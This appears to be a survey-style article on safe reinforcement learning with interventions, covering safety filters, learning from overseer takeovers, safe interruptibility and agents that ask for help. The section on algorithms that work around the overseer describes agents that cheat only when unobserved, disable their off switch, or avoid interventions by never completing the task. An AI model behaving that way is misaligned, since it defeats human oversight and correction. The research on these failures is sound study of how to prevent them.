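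The results were less impressive in Lunar Lander, a game in which the student has to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that it cannot sense. Students that followed the best plan failed an average of 1.6 times during training, compared with 1,229 times for unprotected students. But once the protection was removed, they failed on 10.5% of their landings, while students that had never had any protection failed on 7.9%. Students that had used a single form of protection throughout training failed on 17.6% or 30.0%, depending on the form. Changing the protection during training therefore avoided most, but not all, of the harm that protection did to the student's learning.

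The low failure counts in the table also exclude failures by the earlier students the teacher used to find a good plan. The teacher measured how well each of these students performed without protection at the end of training. Some had followed poor plans, so they probably failed often. Turchetta and colleagues suggest finding the plan in simulation and then using it to train real robots. In their tests, plans did carry over to somewhat different students. In Lunar Lander, students with noisy sensors followed a plan designed for students with perfect sensors and failed on 10.5% of landings, slightly less often than unprotected students with the same noisy sensors.

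### Rewarding the agent for not needing the filter

CBF-RL, the method with which Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot, changes the reward instead. The first part of its name stands for control barrier function, a common way to build a safety filter. The designers choose a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. They then require that

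rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. In words, the closer the robot is to the obstacle, the more slowly it may approach. If α is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot half a metre away at up to half a metre per second. At the edge, it may not approach at all. If the robot proposes a velocity that breaks this rule, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies it.

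CBF-RL uses this filter during training and adds a penalty with two parts. One grows with how badly the proposed velocity breaks the rule, and the other with the size of the filter's correction. For example, a robot half a metre from a wall would receive a small penalty for proposing to approach at 0.6 metres per second and a much larger one for proposing 1.5 metres per second. In Snake, every blocked action received the same penalty.

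Yang and colleagues tested the two components separately on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They ran each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

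As in Snake, training with a filter and no feedback produced a policy that performed worse on its own than one trained with no protection. Adding the safety reward fixed this, and it worked almost as well without the filter as with it. The difference, 91.9% against 92.7%, is small enough to be chance, but it widened to 87.6% against 91.7% when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement. The filter's clearest benefits were in training, where it prevented collisions and helped the agent learn faster.

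Even the best policy failed in about 7% of layouts without the filter. Yang and colleagues still wanted to run a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, without one, because a filter needs accurate information about the robot's position and surroundings, and real sensors are noisy. For obstacles, h was the distance to the nearest one. For stairs, it was the distance between the foot and the front of the next step, where a robot tends to stub its toe.

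The robot slowed down or turned aside when its operator told it to walk into an obstacle. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without seeing them, relying on the sensors in its joints and body. A policy trained without the filter and safety reward caught its feet on the same stairs and stumbled. These demonstrations don't provide a failure rate for the real robot.

### Teaching the agent about states it never visits

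A safety reward can still only teach the agent about situations that occur in training, and the filter prevents the most dangerous ones. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) gets around this by querying the filter directly about those situations.

The experiments use teams of robots whose paths cross. A filter for the whole team has to account for every pair of robots at once. With 20 robots, each calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available between control steps. The filter also has to collect every robot's position and intended action first. A policy that runs separately on each robot takes 0.6 milliseconds, regardless of team size.

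During training, the filter corrects the robots' actions as usual, and the policy learns only from the actions the robots carried out. This avoids the aliasing problem Markgraf and colleagues described, in which unsafe proposals get the credit for safe results. The software also generates situations in which robots are about to hit something, runs the filter on each, and trains the policy to copy the resulting actions. No robot carries out these actions, so none has to come close to a crash.

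The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In their hardest setting, three simulated robots had to cross a space containing four obstacles with no filter. A standard algorithm trained behind the filter had collisions in 98.3% of episodes, compared with 8.0% for an algorithm that learned only from executed actions. Adding the invented situations to either algorithm reduced the collision rate to zero. This is good evidence for the second explanation of the Snake results, because the invented situations supply what a filter normally hides.

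In every setting where each robot sensed only its immediate surroundings, the full method had no collisions, for a total of 1,800 episodes. If the episodes were all alike, the true collision rate would be below about 1 in 600 with 95% confidence. Policies that could observe the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the hardest setting because they cut through narrow gaps where the others waited. However, waiting kept 5% to 7% of the robots in the hardest setting from reaching their goals.

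Gadipudi and colleagues also tested their own version of CBF-RL. With one robot, it was nearly as safe as their method, but with three robots that had realistic acceleration and braking, collisions occurred in 23% to 67% of episodes. With four obstacles, few robots reached their goals. In a crowded space, every route passes close to something, so a penalty for getting close discourages robots from taking any route.

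They also prove a limit on how much damage small copying errors can do. If a robot that controls its velocity directly never exceeds the filter's speed limit by more than ν, it can go at most ν/α past the edge of the safe zone. The errors do not build up over time, because the speed limit gets stricter as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. If ν is 0.1 metres per second and α is 2 per second, the robot can go at most 5 centimetres past the edge, so a safety margin of 10 centimetres would prevent a collision. For robots with momentum, such as drones, the guarantee is too weak to be useful at normal control speeds, so the researchers relied on tests. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five small drones, every drone reached its goal without touching anything.

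Simply copying a filter's corrections is less effective. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) trained simulated racing cars to imitate an expert driver, without any rewards. Cars that copied the expert's original actions broke the safety rules in 15.3% of episodes. Cars that copied a safety-filtered version of those actions still broke the rules in 6.7% of episodes, although every example action was safe. A network never copies its examples perfectly, and ordinary imitation training penalizes an error towards the wall no more than an error away from it.

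Cao and Borrelli's own method alternates between copying the expert and correcting the network's own unsafe actions. It reduced violations to 1.0% with no loss of speed. To find out why, they trained new cars by ordinary imitation on driving data saved from earlier training runs. Violations occurred in 3.6% of episodes when the data came from a run of their method, and in 30.6% when it came from an ordinary imitation run. The situations in the training data therefore seem to matter as much as the instructions that come with them.

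### What separates the successes from the failures

An agent that gets no information about blocked actions usually does badly when the gate is removed, sometimes worse than an agent that never had one. A fixed penalty helps a little. Feedback works better when it reflects how unsafe the proposed action was, as in CBF-RL, or when it gives the agent a safe action to copy.

The way the protection ends matters most when the agent has had little such feedback. The agents in the grid worlds received no penalties for blocked actions, but switching the protection off gradually made them almost completely safe, because they could learn from a small number of real failures. Where even a few failures are unacceptable, the agent has to learn what is unsafe before the protection ends, either from a safety reward or from the filter's outputs for invented situations.

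An agent can also pass a test without its gate and then fail in slightly different conditions. Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies in teams of three robots and then tested them in teams of 16. The version trained without invented situations collided in 8.0% of episodes with three robots and in every episode with 16. The full method had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but collided in 7.0% of episodes with 16. A test with three robots could not have shown how far its safety extended beyond the training conditions.

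For this reason, many of these researchers would still keep a gate after training where they can. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a shield is still needed then, and Cao and Borrelli call a filter a sensible fallback even for their safest policy. Wu and colleagues, whose robots learned the touchdown game with a filter, consider it critical to use the same filter during and after training, so that the policy never has to act in conditions it did not train for.

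## Agents trained only to avoid being interrupted

Most of the agents described so far had a task reward, and the interventions protected them or added a penalty. For many real tasks, nobody can write a good reward function. A skilled driver can't put a number on every moment of driving, but can take the wheel when something looks wrong. Several research groups have therefore studied how much an agent can learn from interventions alone.

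### Learning from when the expert steps in

In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues taught a one-tenth-scale model car to take a sharp corner. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the expert considers a certain standard of driving good enough, takes over as soon as the car falls below it, and hands back control once the car has recovered. An earlier method, HG-DAgger, copies what the expert does during these takeovers and ignores everything else. EIL also learns from when the expert takes over, because an expert who does nothing implicitly approves of the car's driving.

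EIL sorts the recorded steps into three groups. The last 15 steps before a takeover, about 3 metres of driving, count as bad. The car's other steps count as good enough, and the expert's own steps are examples to copy. The learner then fits a cost Q(s, a) for each action, with a fixed limit B, so that

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for good-enough steps
- Q(s, a) > B for bad steps
- Q(s, expert's action) < Q(s, any other action) during a takeover

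The car always takes the action with the lowest cost. The first two conditions depend only on when the expert intervened, so EIL can also learn from an emergency stop alone.

On the real car, EIL needed 311 steps of expert control to corner without collisions. HG-DAgger needed 223, and half as much driving overall, but its car weaved from side to side. Its steering scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for a human driver. Spencer and colleagues explain that the car weaved because HG-DAgger had learned mostly from emergency swerves. A car that only copied full demonstrations was still colliding after 1,680 expert steps.

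The simulated experiments also varied how readily the expert took over. The car learned best when the expert's threshold for intervening was moderate. An expert who intervened at the slightest flaw did more of the driving and kept the car from making instructive mistakes, while one who almost never intervened gave it too little to learn from.

### Interventions as the only reward

In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the agent receives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on these rewards. The expert can still take control for a few steps, and the algorithm learns from what happens, but it doesn't train the agent to imitate the expert. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to avoid interventions learns not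 to get so close, instead of learning to slam on the brakes as it would by copying the driver.

A poor expert can therefore train a good agent. In one test, a simulated two-legged robot learned to walk with the help of an expert that scored only about 20, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. The RLIF agent scored 103, and an HG-DAgger agent scored 12. With a person supervising, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time.

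The simulated expert walked badly but could judge walking well, using a separate value function to rate actions. It usually intervened when this function rated the expert's action higher than the agent's by more than a margin δ. With the same expert but random interventions, the agent scored only 19. Performance also fell when Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate.

Suppose an overseer intervenes whenever the value of the agent's action is more than δ below that of the best available action. An agent that never triggers an intervention then loses at most δ per step, or δ/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the total loss is at most 1 point. These interventions therefore contain nearly all the information in the task reward. An overseer who intervenes only to prevent accidents provides much less information.

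### The lander that never lands

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tried an overseer of this second kind on Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the last section. The overseer stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF agents learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground altogether.

To see why, suppose that a craft just above the pad has two actions. Landing gently is worth 100 points and hovering is worth 0. The craft lands with probability p. The overseer objects to neither action, so the expected number of interventions is

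p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0

for every value of p, while the expected score is 100p. As far as RLIF's reward is concerned, a craft that always hovers is as good as one that always lands.

Suppose the overseer also interrupts hovering. The expected number of interventions is then 1 − p, which is lowest only when the craft always lands. If the overseer notices just one hover in ten, the expected number is 0.1 × (1 − p). Always landing is still the only best policy, but the agent needs more data to find it.

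In this example, the possible policies lie on a line from p = 0 to p = 1. For a task with many states and actions, Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by the share of time it spends on each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These descriptions fill a many-sided solid called a polytope. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of the shares, so the policies with the fewest interventions form one face of the polytope.

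This face shrinks to a single corner if the overseer interrupts every departure from the best action, but it is large and contains both excellent and useless policies if the overseer interrupts only one bad action in one state. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by the gap in task reward between the best and worst policies on the face. In the two-action example, the gap is 100 points for the lenient overseer and 0 for the one who interrupts hovering.

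RLIF's algorithm adds a small bonus for varied actions, so when several policies tie, it favours the most random one. In the example, that policy would land half the time. In the full game, landing ends the episode and the overseer restricts what the craft can do near the ground, so the bonus probably favours staying in the air.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

Their remedy is residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT). It starts from an earlier policy that already has some skill at the task, often from imitating demonstrations, and penalises the agent for departing from it. At each step the agent receives

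−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π, π₀)

where φ(s, a) is the probability of an intervention and π₀ is the earlier policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones. The weight ω is small, so avoiding interventions comes first.

Suppose the earlier policy descends too fast 50% of the time, lands gently 40% of the time and hovers 10% of the time. With a very small ω, RIFT removes the fast descents, which the interventions rule out, and keeps the other two actions in the earlier policy's 4:1 ratio, so the craft lands gently 80% of the time and hovers 20% of the time.

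Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective triggers fewer interventions than the earlier policy, unless it already triggered as few as possible. The proof does not cover the task score, which depends on the earlier policy. They also prove that no rule for choosing among the tied policies works for every task. To illustrate this, they trained an earlier policy only on the intervention penalty. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed its success rate.

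The main tests used a simulated overseer that intervened when an action's value was more than B points below that of the best action, with B set to 1, 3 or 5 in Lunar Lander. By the calculation above, even these strict-looking thresholds could let an agent that never triggered an intervention lose up to 100, 300 or 500 discounted points in the worst case. For comparison, an undiscounted score of 200 counts as a success in the game.

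RLIF did well with highly informative interventions and got worse as B rose. RIFT improved on the earlier policy across the whole range, and its advantage over RLIF was greatest when the overseer was lenient and the earlier policy was good. RIFT also did better than RLIF on the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker. The half-cheetah trained with RLIF avoided interventions by bouncing while it crept forward.

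Pronovost and colleagues then made the overseer unreliable. The table shows how often the trained landers succeeded with the overseer switched off.

| Overseer's fault | RLIF | RIFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 99% |
| Intervenes 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps it should stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps it should stop | 20% | 95% |
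| Needlessly stops about 80% of good runs | 47% | 92% |
| Needlessly stops about 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied a lot between training runs, so small differences in its column mean little. RIFT tolerated missed interventions, which fits the two-action example, where landing was still the best policy even when the overseer noticed only one hover in ten. Needless stops did more harm because each one ended the run and hid what would have come next.

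RIFT does not protect against dangers that the overseer overlooks. When the overseer judged only the horizontal part of the flight, some RIFT landers crashed into the ground. More surprisingly, when the overseer stopped even some descents at speeds the expert used, the RIFT landers learned to come down more slowly than either the expert or the earlier policy, and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed.

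The method also depends on how the learner records a stop. If a stop counts as the end of the task, the agent loses all later reward, as a SAILR agent does. When Pronovost and colleagues tried this with no intervention penalty, the agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore record each stopped run as cut short and include an estimate of the reward that would have followed.

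Designers can keep a task reward where one exists. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, adds intervention penalties to a reward for success. The penalties apply to several steps before a takeover and are largest for the last step. The method penalizes only a limited number of takeovers per episode, so that avoiding them never matters more than finishing the task.

### When people actually intervene

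All the overseers in the RIFT tests were programs. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot through 24 training runs. These supervisors tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times.

This is partly encouraging for RLIF, since a person who intervenes when progress stalls would eventually interrupt a hovering lander. But RLIF puts the whole penalty on the last step before the takeover, even though the cause may be many steps earlier. Its poor results with late interventions suggest this could be a serious problem.

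How far simulated tests can be trusted depends partly on what triggers the simulated overseer to intervene. Teegavarapu and colleagues built one that intervened when progress stalled, and used it to rank six learning algorithms. The ranking was identical to the one from tests with real people. A simulated overseer that reacted to single bad actions, like the one in the RLIF experiments, produced a ranking that matched less closely.

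### Learning as if nobody will intervene

Sometimes an agent should learn nothing from an intervention. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box inside and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing for the trip. An outdoor trip is worth only 0.5 points on average, so the robot may learn to stay inside even though its designers want it to fetch boxes. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

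Whether it does so can depend on one term in the learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from the reward it brings plus the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually carried out)

If we ignore discounting and any later boxes, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0 once the robot is outside. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, so it assigns going outside a value of 1 however often it rains. Sarsa averages the 1s and 0s to get 0.5, so the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the next executed action in its update with one drawn from the robot's own policy, which brings the value back to 1.

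Their proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state forever, so each interruption must have some chance of not taking effect, although that chance can shrink towards zero. A failed interruption does little harm when the robot is out in the rain, but beside an open staircase, this requirement would mean letting the robot fall again and again.

### Algorithms that work around the overseer

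*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the theory to any process that changes an agent's actions. It adds a term to the Markov decision process, P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. This probability can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers an overseer who first simulates the agent to see what it would do in other states.

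One of their tests used such an overseer. The agent chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation, but 10% of the time it gets the other one. Doing the task honestly earns 2 points in reality and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 point more in either. When the agent enters the real task, the overseer simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

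The experiment compared Q-learning, ordinary Sarsa (called Empirical Sarsa), Sarsa with the fix described above (Virtual Sarsa), and an evolution strategy, which tries many policies and favours those with the highest total reward. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the test.

| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
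| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Honest | Cheats | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa calculate values as if the agent's chosen actions will always go through, so they find the best policy for a world without an overseer. Empirical Sarsa accounts for what the overseer will do at later steps, which steers the agent away from the real task, but it still treats the current action as certain to go through. The evolution strategy selects policies only by their total reward, without assuming that any action will go through, so it can discover any behaviour that gets past the overseer, including being honest only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best choices here despite their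 low scores, because the repeated aborts make the flaw in the reward obvious.

Two more tests used small grid worlds. In one, an overseer might stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first pressed a button that disabled its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while agents trained with the other two algorithms pressed it. In the other world, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made most of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did worse here because they do not account for changes to the agent's actions, whether from the overseer or the whisky. Their agents drank the whisky, while the others avoided it.

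Designers can handle both the off switch and the whisky correctly by choosing which action the learner records. It should record the executed action for the off switch and the proposed action for the whisky. Recording the proposed action, as in the filtered environment of Oh and colleagues, lets even Q-learning adapt to the change the whisky causes.

The convergence proofs cover only simple algorithms that store a value for every state and action. Neither paper establishes how policy-gradient methods respond. These methods include A3C, used in the Pong experiment, and PPO, used to train the SAILR agents. Langlois and Everitt report that REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, behaves differently from the other algorithms they analysed.

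RLIF uses a variant of soft actor-critic, which evaluates the next step using the agent's own policy, much like Virtual Sarsa. Without a penalty for interventions, the agent should therefore have little reason to avoid the overseer. But RLIF does penalise interventions, and with such a penalty even a Q-learning agent could gain by pressing the button that disables its off switch. The hovering lander did something similar but harmless by staying where the overseer never intervened. RIFT weakens this incentive if the earlier policy never went near the button, but an agent that learns only from interventions has no reason to avoid pressing it.

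## Agents that decide when to ask for help

Most of the human overseers described so far had to watch the agent all the time, even though most of its actions needed no correction. With an agent-gated method, the person can do something else until the agent asks for help, but then nobody is watching for dangers the agent fails to notice.

Many of these methods build on DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm. The agent acts, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the agent reaches, and the agent trains on all the examples collected so far. DAgger assumes that the expert is always available, so later versions try to limit requests to situations where help matters most.

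### Asking when several policies disagree

One of these versions, EnsembleDAgger, trains several policies on the expert's examples. The policies' proposed actions tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations, so the agent asks for help when the variance of those actions exceeds a fixed threshold.

Disagreement among policies measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how dangerous it is. If five policies all propose the same slight right turn when the expert would turn sharply left, their variance is zero and the agent does not ask for help. The policies may also disagree when a robot arm is moving through empty space, where almost any action would work.

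Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combine this measure of novelty with an estimate of risk. They train a network to estimate the discounted chance Q that the robot will complete its task, and define

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The robot asks for help if the estimated novelty or risk of its current situation exceeds a threshold. The risk estimate is meant to catch familiar but delicate moments, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

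Users choose a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the software sets each threshold at the level that 1% of previously visited states exceed. The robot gets control back once its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median. This condition is stricter than the one for asking, so that control does not keep switching back and forth.

In a simulated ring-and-peg task, a robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to intervene, reached 57, and versions of ThriftyDAgger that used only novelty or only risk reached 49 each. When the ThriftyDAgger robot could still ask for help after training, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. Twenty attempts are too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to about 14%, but the robot evidently asked for help most of the times it would otherwise have failed.

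How much work this saves depends on the cost of being interrupted. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

burden = number of interventions × (cost of switching + length of an intervention)

ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per successful training episode. SafeDAgger, an earlier method that requests help when it predicts a large gap between the robot's action and the person's, averaged 3.89 interventions but only 19.8 human actions. SafeDAgger therefore takes less of the person's time if switching control to the person takes no time. If each switch takes as long as 50 actions, the total time is equivalent to about 88 actions for ThriftyDAgger and 214 for SafeDAgger.

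In a study, 10 participants each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help, and the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots constantly instead of playing the game, but the robots completed an average of only 5.1 tasks, perhaps because one person cannot watch three robots well.

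As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, ThriftyDAgger works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk.

### AIM's score for when an expert would step in

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows that disagreement among policies can be an unreliable signal for when a simulated car should ask for help. In one drive, the car in front turns suddenly and an overseer would take over, but the policies agree too closely to trigger a request. In another, a more experienced agent can already handle a bend safely, but asks for help because its policies still disagree.

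Their method, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), learns a score for how likely an expert would be to step in:

1. The expert watches the first two drives and takes over when necessary. The software stores the situations in which the expert drove and what the expert did.
2. For each of these situations, a network learns to give the expert's action a score of −1. If the agent's current policy would do something clearly different, the network learns to give that action a score of +1.
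3. The network also learns to pass high scores back to earlier steps, discounted by 0.99 per step, so that the agent can ask before it makes a mistake.
4. From then on, the agent asks for help whenever its proposed action scores above a threshold β. The software sets β at the 95th percentile of the scores for states in which the agent has driven, using the actions its current policy would take there.
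5. The expert drives until the squared difference between the two proposed actions is no more than ε, the average squared difference in the situations where the expert has driven.

The agent trains to copy the expert's actions, and the software keeps updating the scores and β. Written out, the loss for step 2 is

(Q(s, a_h) + 1)² + f × (Q(s, a) − 1)²

where a_h is the expert's action, a is the agent's, and f is 1 if their squared difference exceeds ε and 0 otherwise. Suppose the expert brakes before a roadblock and the agent would accelerate. Training pushes the score for accelerating towards +1, and it stays high for as long as the agent keeps making this mistake. An ensemble could stop disagreeing after a few visits to the roadblock, whether or not its policies had learned to brake.

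### Results in the driving simulator

Cai and colleagues tested AIM in MetaDrive, a driving simulator where the car must reach its destination through heavy traffic. The agents trained on 50 maps and then drove without expert help on 50 others. Each method could use up to 2,000 "expert-involved" steps.

| Method | Who decides when to intervene | Steps driven by the expert | Total training steps | Success rate alone |
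| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying full demonstrations | Nobody | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| PVP | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 0.62 |
| EnsembleDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 |
| AIM | Agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |

The expert succeeded 84% of the time, so AIM came close to the highest success rate that can be expected of an imitator. PVP, the strongest method in which the expert decides when to intervene, learns high values for the expert's actions and low values for the agent actions that the expert overrides.

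However, the budget favours the agent-gated methods. It counts every step when the expert decides, because the expert has to watch throughout, but only the steps the expert drives when the agent decides. AIM therefore had nearly five times as many expert-driven steps as PVP and almost four times as much driving in total. The comparison is reasonable if the aim is to save the expert's attention, but it does not show that AIM chooses better moments for the expert to intervene than an expert would. Once both had trained for more than 5,000 steps, AIM and PVP deviated from the expert about equally often in situations that called for hard braking or a sharp turn.

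The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is fairer, since both methods have the same kind of budget. Cai and colleagues criticise earlier methods for using fixed thresholds, but the version of ThriftyDAgger they tested also used quantiles and recalculated them regularly. AIM's advantage therefore probably comes from its score. Looking ahead seems essential, because without step 3 AIM's success rate dropped to 0.57, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) notes that most research on agent-gated methods focuses on whether the agent needs help and rarely studies the timing of the takeover separately.

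The expert was also a neural network, trained for 20 million steps. It could take over instantly and never got tired or distracted. During the first two drives, it intervened whenever its action differed enough from the agent's, which matches AIM's assumption about experts. The people Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded tended instead to step in when the robot's progress stalled. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) describes a gate closer to that behaviour, in which a general-purpose model of task progress triggers the takeover.

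AIM also did best in a grid world where the agent had to open a series of doors. It succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger and 78% for the expert, and used only about 400 expert steps.

### Will the requests ever stop?

AIM's threshold for requesting help is the 95th percentile of the stored states' scores, so about 5% of those states always score above it, unless many scores are tied. Cai and colleagues expect requests to become rarer as the agent improves, because AIM's scores fall towards −1, but the threshold falls with them.

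Suppose the software has stored 100 states. Early in training, the agent still makes serious mistakes, and the five highest scores are above 0.6. Later, the agent copies the expert almost perfectly and every score is below −0.8, but five are still above −0.85. The agent would ask for help if it returned to any of those five states.

The agent can still stop asking for help if it no longer reaches the states with the highest scores. This may have happened in a demonstration on a simple road with traffic cones and a roadblock. After 2,000 steps, the AIM agent asked for help only near these obstacles. After 3,000, it no longer asked at the roadblock, and after 4,000, it did not ask at all, while ThriftyDAgger still asked near both the cones and the roadblock.

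There is less sign that the requests were dying out on the varied roads of the main experiment. AIM's expert drove 24% of steps and ThriftyDAgger's drove 21%. Both figures are well above 5%, partly because each request can lead to many steps of expert driving. AIM's intervention rate was lower than ThriftyDAgger's for the first 4,000 steps, so it was probably higher later. Training ended when the budget ran out, so the experiment could not test whether the requests would eventually have stopped.

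The way AIM stores states could even make requests more common. The software uses a list of states to set the threshold β, but adds a state only when the agent drives, so the list omits most states that trigger a request. Suppose the list has 1,000 states, 50 of them with scores above β, and the agent adds 1,000 more that all score below it. To keep 5% of the list above β, the software has to lower β until 100 states exceed it. If the scores and the kinds of roads stayed the same, the agent would ask for help more often. In practice, the scores change as the agent learns, which may outweigh this effect.

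A quantile can also set too low a limit on help for a bad agent. If an agent is in danger in 30% of its states, a rule that selects the top 5% will miss most of the dangerous ones. The percentage limits how much of the expert's time the agent uses, and it is a poor measure of how much help the agent needs.

In the published procedure, the software calculates the hand-back threshold, ε, after the first two drives, and ε isn't listed among the quantities updated later. With a fixed ε, an improving agent gets control back sooner, so the expert drives less even if the number of requests stays the same. If the software instead recalculated ε from the current policy, the standard would become stricter as the agent improved. For example, squared differences of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.14 have an average of 0.05, and three of the four are below it. If the agent improved and all four became ten times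 smaller, the average would be 0.005, and the same three would be below it.

A simple way to reduce the requests would be to have the agent ask only if its score is above both β and a fixed level such as 0, halfway between the two labels. A nearly perfect agent would then stop asking, but if the scores were wrong, an agent could also stop while it was still dangerous. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the budget over time, for instance by allowing fewer requests after training or at night. This would reduce requests on schedule, regardless of how much the agent had learned.

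### When requests and failures can both fade

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent can never safely stop asking for help, even with a perfect rule for when to ask. It also identifies conditions under which the agent can safely stop.

In their model, the agent faces a sequence of T situations. In each one, it either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe, so the chance of getting through the whole sequence is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes μ. Its regret is

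regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe)

Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Their requirement on regret is stricter than the usual one in learning theory, which is only that the average loss per step approach zero. The usual requirement would allow a fatal mistake if T were large enough.

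They also assume that the agent can learn from similar situations. If x and x′ are two situations, using the mentor's action for x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. Without some assumption of this kind, nothing the mentor showed the agent would help in a new situation.

#### Why it fails in general

Even with this assumption, any agent that asks for help in a share of situations that approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof represents situations as random numbers between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, and the other is slightly risky in the middle but harmless at the edges. The safe action can therefore change from one section to the next without breaking the similarity assumption, so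 the agent learns nothing about other sections from advice about one.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent acts a million times but asks for help only 1,000 times. It gets no advice about at least 9,000 of the sections, where it will spend about 900,000 steps. If it guesses, it will be wrong on about 450,000 of them. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000. The expected number of catastrophes is then about 450,000/40,000 = 11.25, compared with zero for the mentor, and the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding them all.

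#### Why it can succeed

The agent cannot succeed here because the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern it could learn. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in the usual sense. For example, the mentor might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, and the agent has to learn only that distance. For many such families, including this one, the theorem also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in a few places. A stronger condition on the family removes this requirement.

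The agent combines two methods:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually follows one drawn at random according to the weights. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently.
- Before it carries out an action, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks for help.

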